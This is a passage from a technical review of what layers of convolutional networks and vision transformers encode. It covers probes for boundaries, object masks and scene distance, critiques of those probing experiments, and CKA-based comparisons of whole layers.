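|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 5 | 1 | 0.595 | 0.582 |
| conv2_2 | 14 | 2 | 0.697 | 0.673 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 4 | 0.738 | 0.717 |
| conv4_3 | 92 | 8 | 0.740 | 0.672 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 16 | 0.606 | 0.429 |

The first side output does no better than the Canny detector, a hand-designed method from 1986 that scores 0.600. A unit with a 5-pixel field can detect a change in brightness, but it cannot tell a stripe on the rug from the outline of the dog's back. The best single maps come from conv3_3 and conv4_3, whose fields are large enough to cover part of an object.

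Conv5_3 still carries information about boundaries despite its lower score. Its positions lie 16 pixels apart, which makes it hard to place a thin line accurately, and misplaced lines lower the F-score. Averaging the first four maps gave 0.760, and adding the conv5_3 map raised this to 0.774, so it contributed something that the finer layers lacked. The fused map reached 0.782, close to the 0.80 that human annotators score against each other.

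Xie and Tu started from VGG-16's ImageNet weights but retrained the whole network on contours, so its layers are no longer those of a classifier. They also trained a version with a loss on the fused map but not on the separate side outputs. Its F-score was nearly as good (0.771), but the progression from fine detail to large outlines disappeared. The first two maps followed no clear order, and the later maps missed many important boundaries. At least part of the progression therefore came from the side losses, so we can't assume that ImageNet training alone would produce it.

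### Hypercolumns

Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014), in *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization*, wanted to combine the strengths of early and late layers. An early unit can place a vertical bar precisely, but it responds in the same way to a horse's leg and a tree trunk. The last layers separate horses from trees but say little about where the leg is. A hypercolumn stacks the outputs of several layers above one pixel into a single vector. Since the layers have different grids, interpolation first enlarges each one:

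$$\mathbf{f}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, \mathbf{F}_k ,$$

where $\mathbf{F}_k$ is the layer's vector at grid position $k$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is large when $k$ lies close to pixel $i$. With three layers of AlexNet (pool2, conv4 and the fully connected layer fc7), a hypercolumn has 256 + 384 + 4,096 = 4,736 numbers.

An object detector first draws a box around each object. A logistic regression then classifies each point on a 50 by 50 grid over the box as inside or outside the object. Position within the box matters because, in a box around a person, something that looks like a nose probably belongs to that person if it is near the top but not if it is near the bottom. Hariharan and colleagues therefore trained separate classifiers for different parts of the box and interpolated between them.

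The table gives mean average precision on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted mask overlaps the true one by at least the stated amount.

| Features | AlexNet, 50% overlap | AlexNet, 70% overlap | VGG, 50% overlap | VGG, 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc7 only | 44.0 | 16.3 | 52.6 | 22.4 |
| Hypercolumn | 49.1 | 29.1 | 56.5 | 37.0 |

The earlier layers helped most when the mask had to be accurate. In AlexNet they added 5 points at 50% overlap and almost 13 at 70%. They also helped locate small body parts. In a separate test on people, the score rose from 2.8 to 11.5 for the left wrist and from 34.0 to 57.5 for the nose. The score for labelling horse parts rose from 16.6 to 27.8, though labelling of bird parts got slightly worse.

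fc7 is an extreme case of a late layer, since it has no grid at all. It holds one vector for the whole box, so any shape in its masks has to come from the separate classifiers, which learn roughly where in the box an object of that kind tends to be. The comparison therefore doesn't tell us how well conv5 would do alone.

Hariharan and colleagues' backbone is closer to an ordinary classifier than Xie and Tu's, but it isn't one. They did not train the network on segmentation for the masks in the table, but they took it from an object detector they had retrained. A detector's training includes labelled boxes, which give some information about where objects end. In other experiments, they also trained the network on the final task, which raised the average body-part score from 17.0 to 18.5.

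### Object masks from a frozen ResNet

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, froze ResNets trained on ImageNet and used PASCAL VOC to train small convolutional read-outs on one stage at a time. One read-out predicted a binary mask separating all objects from the background, and another predicted the category of each pixel. In the simplest version, each read-out was a single 3 by 3 convolution, so it could combine a position with its immediate neighbours.

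The ResNet-50 scores are mean intersection over union, in percent. Stage 1 is the first convolution, and stages 2 to 5 are conv2 to conv5.

| Features | Mask | Class map |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| Stage 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Stage 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| Stage 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Stage 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| Stages 2 to 5 together | 77.3 | 53.7 |
| Random weights, last stage | 48.0 | 6.1 |
| Network trained on the task, last stage | 80.2 | 62.7 |

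The mask is as good at stage 4 as at stage 5, while the class map gains another 17 points between them. So a ResNet-50 trained only on labels makes objects separable from their surroundings before it has finished identifying the object at each position. ResNet-101 shows the same pattern, with mask scores of 73.2 at stage 4 and 72.1 at stage 5. In the standard network, stage 5 also has half as many positions along each side as stage 4, so its mask might have improved on a finer grid.

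The mask column needs a baseline because even a mask that finds no objects can score well above zero. If objects covered a quarter of the pixels, marking everything as background would score 75% on the background and 0% on objects, for a mean of 37.5%. A network with random weights is a better baseline than this constant mask because it still mixes neighbouring pixels and applies nonlinear functions, and its outputs contain much of the image. A probe that does well on such a network is using the pixels, the architecture or regularities in the data set, none of which depend on training the network.

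Islam and colleagues describe the amount of shape in the first three stages as surprising, but stage 1 scores 44.7, below the 48.0 from the last stage of the random network. This baseline isn't ideal for stage 1, because the random network's own first stage might score differently. Still, by this comparison, the case for early object shape depends on stages 2 and 3.

The mask score also depends on the size of the read-out. With three convolutions instead of one, it rose from 70.6 to 79.8 for the trained network and from 48.0 to 58.0 for the random network. The larger read-out added about as much to either network, so the advantage of training changed little, from 22.6 points to 21.8. The trained network's 79.8 was only 2.4 points below the score of a network trained for the task with the same read-out, but this small gap may not mean that the classifier contains almost complete object outlines,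 since the larger read-out also improved the random network.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check for probes of language models, called a control task. The researcher keeps the network and the probe but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that still depend on the input. For photographs, one could sort patches into a few hundred groups by colour and assign each group a random distance. A probe that learns these distances nearly as well as the real ones probably scores well because of its own capacity. Random weights don't test this directly, because they change the network's outputs as well as removing the training, so a study can pass one control and fail the other.

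Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of a layer's dimensions encode shape. They used style transfer to repaint photographs in new textures, making pairs of images with the same shapes in different textures and pairs with the same texture on different objects. Correlation in a unit's responses across the first kind of pair counts towards shape, and correlation across the second counts towards texture. In ResNet-50, the estimated share for shape rose from 12.5% at stage 1 to 17.0% at stage 5, while the share for texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. The formula divides the layer in proportion to summed correlations, so these shares are better for comparing stages than for counting units.

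The masks depended on texture. On repainted photographs, the ImageNet network scored 45.7 for the mask and 8.5 for the class map, while a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images scored 60.3 and 26.4. The outline that a probe recovers from an ordinary classifier may be largely the edge of a familiar texture, at least when the probe has to find the whole object.

### Objects and their arrangement in a room

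A mask doesn't record how objects are arranged. Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, studied how convnets represent arrangement, without fitting a probe. They rendered 15 sets of four images, each showing a room with four pieces of furniture. For each set, they chose two collections of furniture from the same categories (a different lamp, a different chair) and put each collection in two arrangements.

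They then compared a layer's responses to pairs of images. Let $D_o$ be the distance between the responses when the objects differ but the arrangement is the same, and $D_c$ the distance when the arrangement differs but the objects are the same. Their index is

$$I = \frac{D_o - D_c}{D_o + D_c}.$$

If new furniture changes the responses by 0.3 and a new arrangement changes them by 0.5, then $I = -0.2/0.8 = -0.25$. Negative values mean the layer is more sensitive to arrangement, and positive values mean it is more sensitive to the objects.

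In AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained to classify scenes, the index was negative in early layers and positive at the end, although AlexNet's final value narrowly missed statistical significance. The index's correlation with layer order ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. The same architectures trained on ImageNet objects gave similar curves, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.84. Removing the walls and floor made little difference to the curves, even though it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy at naming the rooms from 48% to 8%.

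Untrained versions also showed a rise, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.69, so much of the trend comes from the architecture. Moving a sofa across a room also changes more pixels than swapping it for another sofa, which would make early layers look sensitive to arrangement whatever they had learned. However, the final index became clearly positive in most trained networks but in only one untrained network, DenseNet-161. In three of the four networks, training also increased the relative sensitivity to arrangement in the middle layers.

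Another comparison is better evidence that late layers retain some layout. Tang and colleagues shifted all the furniture left or right together, without changing its arrangement. Early layers responded more to this shift than to a rearrangement, while the final layers responded more to the rearrangement. A simple response to position would not explain that reversal. The networks also had no obvious need for layout information, since moving the furniture does not change the type of room.

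### Boundaries and scene distance in ViT-B/16

Sanghavi probed all thirteen layers of a frozen ViT-B/16 trained on the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k, counting the patch and position vectors before the first block as layer 0. For each property and layer, Sanghavi fitted a linear probe with 769 parameters and a small two-layer network with about 197,000, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights. This gave 52 probes per property, with one run per setting.

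The boundary probes used 200 training and 200 test photographs. Average precision measures how well a probe ranks boundary patches above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.34, which is the share of boundary patches in the test set. The distance probes used 675 training and 654 test images of indoor scenes. Their error is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and true distances, in units of 10 metres, so 0.0875 means 87.5 cm.

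| Layer | Boundary score, trained | Boundary score, random | Gain | Distance error, trained | Distance error, random | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.064 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.220 | 0.1076 | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0.0887 | 0.1112 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.232 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 | 0.0236 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.233 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 | 0.0216 |
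| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.204 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 | 0.0247 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.024 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 | 0.0099 |

Boundaries and distance are both much easier to read from the middle of the trained network than from the random one, which is good evidence that training on class labels alone puts information about them into the patch tokens. For distance, layer 8 of the trained network improves on the same layer with random weights by about 22%. Sanghavi gives 23% over a baseline of about 0.107, but these figures are inconsistent because a drop from 0.107 to 0.0875 is 18%.

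The random network's boundary score of about 0.60 is well above 0.34. At layer 0, a linear probe can compute little more than a weighted sum of a patch's pixels. A sum that is high for a change from light to dark is low for a change from dark to light, so no single sum can detect both. Even random nonlinear layers produce some outputs that respond to contrast in either direction, which is probably why the random score rises from 0.392 to almost 0.60. For distance, Sanghavi attributes the random network's performance to the position vectors.

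Both properties become harder to read in the last layers. At layer 12, the trained network keeps about 10% of its best gain for boundaries and about 40% for distance. Sanghavi attributes this decline to the last layers specialising in classification and discarding spatial detail. Another partial cause may be that training doesn't directly shape what block 12 adds to the patch tokens, since the class scores never use it. However, the boundary score is already lower at layer 8 than at layer 5, so the last block can't explain the whole decline.

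The larger probe did slightly worse than the linear one at its best layer, with 0.826 against 0.833 for boundaries and 0.0920 against 0.0875 for distance. Sanghavi concludes that both properties are mainly linear. A linear probe can certainly read them, but the larger probe probably overfitted, since it did worse on new images. The 675 training images for distance provide about 132,000 patches, but patches from the same room are far from independent. More data might still reveal nonlinear information.

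### Whether boundaries come before distance

Sanghavi's main claim is that the network forms a spatial hierarchy, in which information about boundaries peaks at layer 5 and information about distance peaks at layer 8. The paper compares this with the primate visual cortex, where early areas respond to edges and later ones to more complex structure. It suggests that distance peaks later because the model has to combine information from across the image, while a boundary depends on local contrast.

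The results give little support to a delay of that length. The linear probe's distance error is 0.0875 at both layer 5 and layer 8, and 0.0878 at layer 6, a difference of 3 millimetres. The root-mean-square error favours layer 8 over layer 5 by 2 millimetres. With a single run per setting, differences this small can't identify a peak. Sanghavi says that the offset appears with both types of probe, but the larger probe does best at layers 6 to 7 for boundaries and at layer 6 for distance, which is, if anything, the opposite order.

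The case for an order is stronger when it rests on when each property first becomes readable. By layer 3, the boundary score is within 0.016 of its maximum, while the distance error has made only about a fifth of its eventual improvement. The distance error then falls from 0.1076 to 0.0887 in a single block. On these figures, distance lags behind boundaries by about one layer. I would not rely much on this either, because a poorly fitted probe at layer 3 could produce the same pattern. The two properties were also measured on different photographs and different scales, so their progress can't be compared exactly.

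Some distance cues are also local, and some boundaries depend on more than local detail. *DepthCues* (2024), a benchmark for large vision models, lists six cues that people use to judge distance in a single picture: elevation, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size, and texture gradient. Perspective may need a wide view, but a texture gradient or a shadow can be visible within a small region. As for boundaries, an annotator has to recognise the brown dog to trace it against the brown sofa.

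Information about distance and information about boundaries also overlap. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), which introduces the model LingBot-Vision, argues that a linear probe needs features that vary smoothly within a surface and change sharply where one object hides another to predict distance well. In the paper's tests, LingBot-Vision's advantage over other models was larger on indoor scenes than on road scenes, which have fewer nearby boundaries of this kind. Its developers trained it with an emphasis on boundaries, so they had reason to favour this explanation. But if they are right, a good distance score already reflects some information about boundaries, and the two results are not separate steps in a hierarchy.

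### Removing and swapping the distance direction

Sanghavi also altered the tokens, to test how the network stores distance. The probe's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ picks out one direction in the 768-dimensional space. Writing $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ for the same direction with length 1, ablation removes a token's component along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}} .$$

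As a control, Sanghavi removed ten random directions instead, one at a time.

| Layer | Original error | Probe direction removed | Increase | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1127 | 0.2850 | 153% | 0.1228 |
| 5 | 0.0875 | 0.2291 | 162% | 0.0874 |
| 6 | 0.0878 | 0.1305 | 49% | 0.0892 |
| 8 | 0.0875 | 0.1601 | 83% | 0.0874 |
| 12 | 0.0992 | 0.2331 | 135% | 0.0992 |

Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49% to 165% across all thirteen layers. Sanghavi writes that removing random directions changed it by less than 1%, but the paper's table shows increases of 9% at layer 0 and nearly 2% at layer 6. Sanghavi concludes that the network concentrates its information about distance in a single direction.

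The experiment can't show this, because the result follows from the algebra. The probe predicts $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$. Suppose $\mathbf{w} = (3, 4)$, $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$ and $b = 1$, so the prediction is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11. Then $\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}} = 2$, so ablation turns $\mathbf{h}$ into $(0.8, -0.6)$. The new prediction is 2.4 − 2.4 + 1 = 1, which is $b$. If the probe stays the same, it predicts this same distance for every patch in every photograph after the ablation, whatever the network had encoded.

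The error after ablation depends only on how far the constant $b$ lies from the true distances. Those distances are the same at every layer, so the error differs between layers only because $b$ does. The small increase in error at layer 6, which Sanghavi takes as a sign that several directions share the information there, may instead mean that the probe at that layer learned a $b$ closer to the true distances.

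The comparison with random directions doesn't support the argument either, because a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$, so removing it usually has little effect on any linear probe. Sanghavi also removed the probe's direction gradually and found that the error at layer 8 rose smoothly. This was also inevitable, because removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the component gives the prediction $(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$, which moves in a straight line towards $b$ as $\alpha$ increases.

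Sanghavi concedes that ablation harms the probe by construction, and that the experiment doesn't show that the model uses distance to classify images. A more informative test would be to fit a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe could still predict distance, the information was not confined to one direction.

The second intervention is more interesting because it follows a change through the running network. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different distances. At layer $L$, a token $\mathbf{s}$ from the source image kept everything except its component along the probe direction, which came from a token $\mathbf{d}$ in the destination image instead:

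$$\mathbf{s}' = \mathbf{s} + \big((\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{s})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}}_L\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}_L .$$

The later blocks then ran as usual, and the probes at those layers measured how far the predicted distances had moved towards the destination image. A value of 1 would mean the whole effect survived.

| Changed at layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
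|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

A change at layer 8 lasts much longer than one at layer 1. Sanghavi infers that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer instead of passing it along unchanged, and that the middle layers hold the most stable version.

The decay could also arise because each layer's probe has its own direction. If later blocks left the swapped component untouched in the residual stream, but the next layer's probe pointed 60 degrees away from the first, that probe would register only half of the change (apart from differences in scale), because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Separating the two explanations requires the angles between the probe directions. The strong persistence at layer 8 might mean that the network maintains distance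 there, or that neighbouring probes happen to point in similar directions. The experiment measures the effect on later distance probes, not on the class scores.

### Distance and surface orientation in other transformers

Sanghavi's paper is a single-author preprint about one model, and results from a newer model differ. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) analysed the large version of DINOv3, a 24-layer successor to DINO and DINOv2 trained without labels. On 100 images from the same indoor data set that Sanghavi used, scene distance became steadily easier to predict towards the last layer, with no peak in the middle layers.

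Their regression was a much easier test than Sanghavi's, whose probes had to work on new photographs. For each image and layer, they fitted a separate linear model from the 1,024 numbers in each token to the distances in that image. They describe no test on other patches or images. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels gives 1,200 patches, so the model would have almost as many weights as patches. Even random numbers in place of the tokens would then explain about 85% of the variation in distance.

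In a second analysis that avoids this problem, Wang and colleagues averaged the tokens of each image and checked whether images with similar averages also had similar distance maps. This agreement also grew with layer depth, though it could partly reflect the type of room, since two corridors resemble each other in many ways besides their distances. Still, both measures rise through the last layer, so the late layers of DINOv3 are probably a better source of distance information than those of the supervised ViT.

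This rules out a general rule that transformers keep distance in the middle layers and lose it at the end. It doesn't refute Sanghavi's result for ViT-B/16, because the models differ in size, training data and objective, and Sanghavi says that networks trained without labels may have different profiles. Wang and colleagues built a distance predictor around the final layer but still used four earlier layers as supplements. This reduced the root-mean-square error on the indoor test set only slightly, from 21.2 cm with the usual evenly spaced layers to 20.6 cm.

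The distance decoder in *SPACE-CLIPv2* (2026) starts with the average of layers 10 to 12 of a frozen CLIP model and moves back through overlapping groups to layers 4 to 6 as it adds finer detail. This applies the older idea of hypercolumns to a model whose grid has the same resolution at every layer. The order is a design choice and doesn't measure where CLIP encodes distance.

The evidence on surface orientation, or which way a surface faces at each point, can't be assigned to a layer. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested frozen models on both distance and orientation, but its probe combined several layers and was much more powerful than a linear one. Some models did very well, while others gave little more than coarse predictions, such as that floors face upwards. A probe could make that prediction from features that identify a floor, or even from a patch's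 position near the bottom of the picture, without any information about the particular surface. A layer-by-layer study of orientation would therefore need the random-weight control at least as much as Sanghavi's study of distance did.

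## Comparing whole layers of the two architectures

A probe tests a layer for one property at a time and needs data labelled for that property. Researchers can also compare two whole layers without choosing a property, but the layers rarely have the same shape. For one image, the conv2 stage of ResNet-50 produces 802,816 numbers and a block of ViT-B/16 produces 151,296, and the individual numbers don't correspond. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how each layer arranges the same set of images relative to one another.

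### How CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for neural networks in 2019. The researcher runs the same $n$ images through both layers and stores the resulting vectors as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The matrix $K = XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of images in one layer, and $L = YY^{\top}$ holds the same for the other. Multiplying on both sides by $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ centres each matrix, which has the same effect as subtracting every unit's mean. Then

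$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, multiplies the centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the images show a brown dog, a grey cat and a brown sofa. Layer A has two units and gives the vectors (4, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 2). Subtracting their mean, (3, 2), leaves (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). Layer B has one unit, with values 5, 5 and 2, which become 1, 1 and −2. The centred matrices are

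$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding the products gives 36. Doing the same for each matrix with itself gives 40 and 36, so the CKA is $36/\sqrt{40 \times 36} \approx 0.95$. Both layers separate the sofa from the animals. A layer with one unit for "brown" might have the values 3, 0 and 3, which group the dog with the sofa. Its CKA with layer B would be only 0.25.

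Three images are far too few in practice, because two layers with one random unit each would score 0.5 on average. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) therefore averages an unbiased estimate of HSIC over batches, so the result doesn't depend on the batch size.

Rotating a layer or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, so the random rotation in the Network Dissection experiment would not affect it. Stretching one direction more than the others does change CKA, whereas no invertible linear transformation changes older measures such as canonical correlation analysis. Kornblith and colleagues showed that such measures fail when a layer has more dimensions than there are images. With 10,000 images and 800,000 numbers for each, some linear map can turn almost any arrangement of the images into any other, so all layers would look alike.

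### The similarity maps of ViTs and ResNets

Raghu and colleagues computed CKA for every pair of layers in ResNets and ViTs of several sizes, most of them trained on Google's JFT images. They counted normalisation steps and the hidden values inside the MLPs as layers, so ResNet-50 has about 120 layers by their count. In the ViTs, early and late layers were highly similar, and the whole similarity map looked fairly uniform. The ResNet maps showed distinct stages, with much less similarity between low and high layers.

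The lower half of ResNet-50 was most similar to about the lowest quarter of ViT-L/16, and the upper half to roughly the next third. The ViT's last layers had no close match in the ResNet, probably because they mainly change the CLS token. The pattern also held for a larger pair, where the lowest 100 layers of ResNet-152 best matched the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14. A ViT seems to need far fewer layers than a ResNet to reach a similar arrangement of images.

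Attention may not be the only cause. Raghu and colleagues also made preliminary maps for MLP-Mixer, a network that exchanges information between patches without attention. These maps looked more like the ViT maps than the ResNet ones.

### Near and far attention

Raghu and colleagues measured how far across the image a ViT token reaches by computing each head's attention distance, the average distance from a patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. If a token's attention weight is 0.5 on itself, 0.3 on a patch 16 pixels away and 0.2 on one 160 pixels away, its attention distance is 0 + 4.8 + 32 = 36.8 pixels. They averaged this distance over 5,000 images.

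In ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, the first two blocks had both short-range and long-range heads, and the last two had only long-range ones. When the same models were trained on ImageNet alone, their early heads did not learn to attend locally, and the models classified much less accurately. The smaller ViT-B/32 did learn local heads from ImageNet alone and gained little from the larger data set. Raghu and colleagues conclude that local processing in early layers is important for good performance. The correlation suggests this, but a large model trained on too little data may also perform badly for other reasons.

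They also split the output of the first ViT block by attention head and compared each part with early ResNet layers. Similarity was highest for the local heads and fell steadily as attention distance increased. So an early ViT layer computes something like convnet features, along with others that early convnet layers don't have.

Attention distance describes a single attention step, whereas an effective receptive field reflects all the computation up to a given layer. Raghu and colleagues estimated these fields by measuring how strongly each input pixel influenced the vector at the centre of the grid. ResNet-50's fields grew gradually. ViT-B/32's were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network, but the centre token's own patch always stood out. That patch was much less prominent in the output of the attention step alone, before the shortcut added the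 earlier contents of the residual stream.

### The effect of skip connections

Shortcuts, or skip connections, also help explain why the ViT maps are so uniform. For each block, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector arriving through the shortcut by the length of what the block added. The ratios were much higher in ViT-B/16 than in a ResNet. In the first half of the ViT, the CLS token passed through largely unchanged while the blocks altered the patch tokens substantially, and the pattern reversed in the second half.

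They then trained ViTs with the skip connections missing from one block. The layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. This is good evidence that the skip connections cause the uniformity. It also limits what we can infer from high similarity, because if a block adds a vector a tenth as long as the existing one, the dot products between images change little, whatever the new vector encodes.

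### Location in the final layer

Raghu and colleagues tested whether late layers preserve location by computing the CKA between the vector at one position in the final block and each patch of the input image. In ViTs, tokens from the interior of the image matched their own patch best, while tokens at the border also matched other border patches. In the last layer of ResNet-50, a position matched patches across much of the image about equally well, although earlier layers preserved location better.

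ViT-B/32 has a 7 by 7 grid, the same as the last stage of ResNet-50, so grid resolution can't explain the difference. The position vectors alone can't explain it either, because a token's position vector is the same for every image and centring removes it.

However, the two networks also read out the class differently. ResNet-50 averages all its final positions, while the standard ViT uses only the CLS token. Raghu and colleagues trained another ViT-B/32 with global average pooling (GAP) in place of the CLS token, and changed little else except to lower the initial learning rate. The GAP model's final tokens were much less localised. At least part of the apparent difference between convnets and transformers therefore comes from the readout.

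Results from linear classifiers fitted to single tokens support this explanation. In the late layers of both ResNet-50 and the GAP ViT, a classifier could predict the image's class fairly well from one position. In the last layer of the GAP ViT, a single token did about as well as the average of all tokens. In the CLS version, single patch tokens did poorly. Average pooling encourages the network to put information about the whole image in every final position, while with a CLS token the patch tokens can remain local. Training a ResNet without average pooling would show how much of the difference remains.

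### Six training objectives in one architecture

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of training the same architecture, ViT-B/16. The six were supervised training, CLIP, DINO, MAE, MoCo-v3 (which learns to match views of the same image) and BEiT (which restores masked patches but has no separate decoder).

In all six models, attention distance was fairly long in the first layers and fell around layers 3 to 6. It rose again in the supervised ViT, CLIP, DINO and MoCo, but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT, which have to reconstruct every part of the image. The long distances in the first layers and the local heads in the last layers of MAE and BEiT both differ from Raghu and colleagues' account. Whether a ViT's late layers attend globally therefore depends on its training objective.

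Every model had heads that attended to a neighbouring patch in a fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. Walmer and colleagues call these offset local attention heads and suggest that ViTs need them to detect how features are arranged. A convolution does this automatically, because its kernel has a separate weight for each neighbour.

They also turned attention maps into object masks by keeping the patches that received the top 60% of a head's attention. The masks' overlap with labelled objects levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six models, which they take as evidence that ViTs separate foreground from background by the middle layers. But they report only the best head in each layer, and objects in photographs tend to be near the centre, so a head that always attends to the centre would also overlap fairly well with them. In the supervised ViT and CLIP, the overlap dropped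 around the middle of the network, where attention turned into sparse, repeating patterns with no obvious spatial meaning. Categories became easier to separate in these layers, so a layer can represent categories well even when its attention maps don't match the objects.

The CKA between final layers depended on which tokens were compared. The CLS tokens of the supervised ViT and CLIP were fairly similar, but their patch tokens were not. The patch tokens of DINO, MoCo and MAE were highly similar to one another, even though MAE has a very different objective. The lack of a direct loss on the final patch tokens of the supervised ViT and CLIP can't fully explain why those tokens differed, because DINO's loss also uses only the CLS token.

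The best layer also depended on the task. The table gives the best score for each model, with the layer in brackets. Keypoint matching means finding the same part, such as an ear, in two images.

| Model | Image class (% correct) | Object masks in video (0 to 1) | Keypoint matching (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 83.8 (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6 (9) |
| CLIP | 75.8 (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7 (8) |
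| DINO | 76.1 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) |
| MoCo-v3 | 71.6 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) |
| MAE | 45.2 (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) |

The supervised ViT was much better than MAE at classifying images, as expected for a model trained on the same labels, but only slightly better at tracking an object's mask through a video. It tracked masks best at its eighth layer, whereas DINO and MAE did best at their twelfth.

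### What CKA can miss

CKA can be low for two layers that are almost identical. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a layer and a copy in which a single image's vector, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, has moved very far away. For centred data, their result gives the limit

$$\text{CKA} \to \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

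where $d$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively fill. With 10,000 images, a vector of typical length and $d = 100$, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 of the images have not moved.

CKA can also fall sharply if the images form two groups and one group moves directly away from the other, even though a linear classifier separates them exactly as well as before. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have much higher or lower CKA values without noticeably changing their outputs.

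Outliers can affect real similarity maps too. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen and Raghu (2022) traced large blocks of similar layers to a few dominant images that shared simple statistics. These images could change with the random seed. The skip-connection experiment makes outliers a less likely explanation for the uniform ViT maps, though it doesn't rule out some influence.

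The opposite error, in which CKA is high even though one layer lacks something the other contains, is more serious for boundaries and scene layout. Suppose a layer has two independent components with variances of 100 and 1, and only the smaller encodes scene distance. If the next layer deletes the smaller component, a distance probe falls to chance, but the CKA between the layers is $100/\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}$, or 0.99995. Davari and colleagues cite earlier experiments on real networks in which removing low-variance components reduced probe accuracy much more than CKA suggested.

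Linear CKA, the usual version, also mostly reflects large-scale structure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared it with a version that gives close neighbours more weight and found clearly different patterns of similarity between models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two layers can rank all distances between images identically, so that every image has the same neighbours in both, and still fail a test based on CKA.

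Whole-layer comparisons are also limited because each row of their matrices stands for an entire photograph. The living-room picture gets one row, and no entry compares the dog's head with its hindquarters or with the sofa. Boundaries and object binding are relations within a picture, so one number computed from these matrices can't show whether a layer represents them.

### Nearest neighbours in four large models

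Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, used a measure based on neighbours instead of CKA. For each image $i$ out of $N$, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A and looked up that neighbour's rank in layer B, $r_i$. The information imbalance is the average rank, scaled:

$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \frac{2}{N}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\right).$$

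With 10,000 images, if every image has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, the average rank is 1 and the imbalance is almost 0. If the layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 5,000 and the imbalance is 1. Unlike CKA, the measure is asymmetric, so layer A may predict layer B's neighbours better than B predicts A's.

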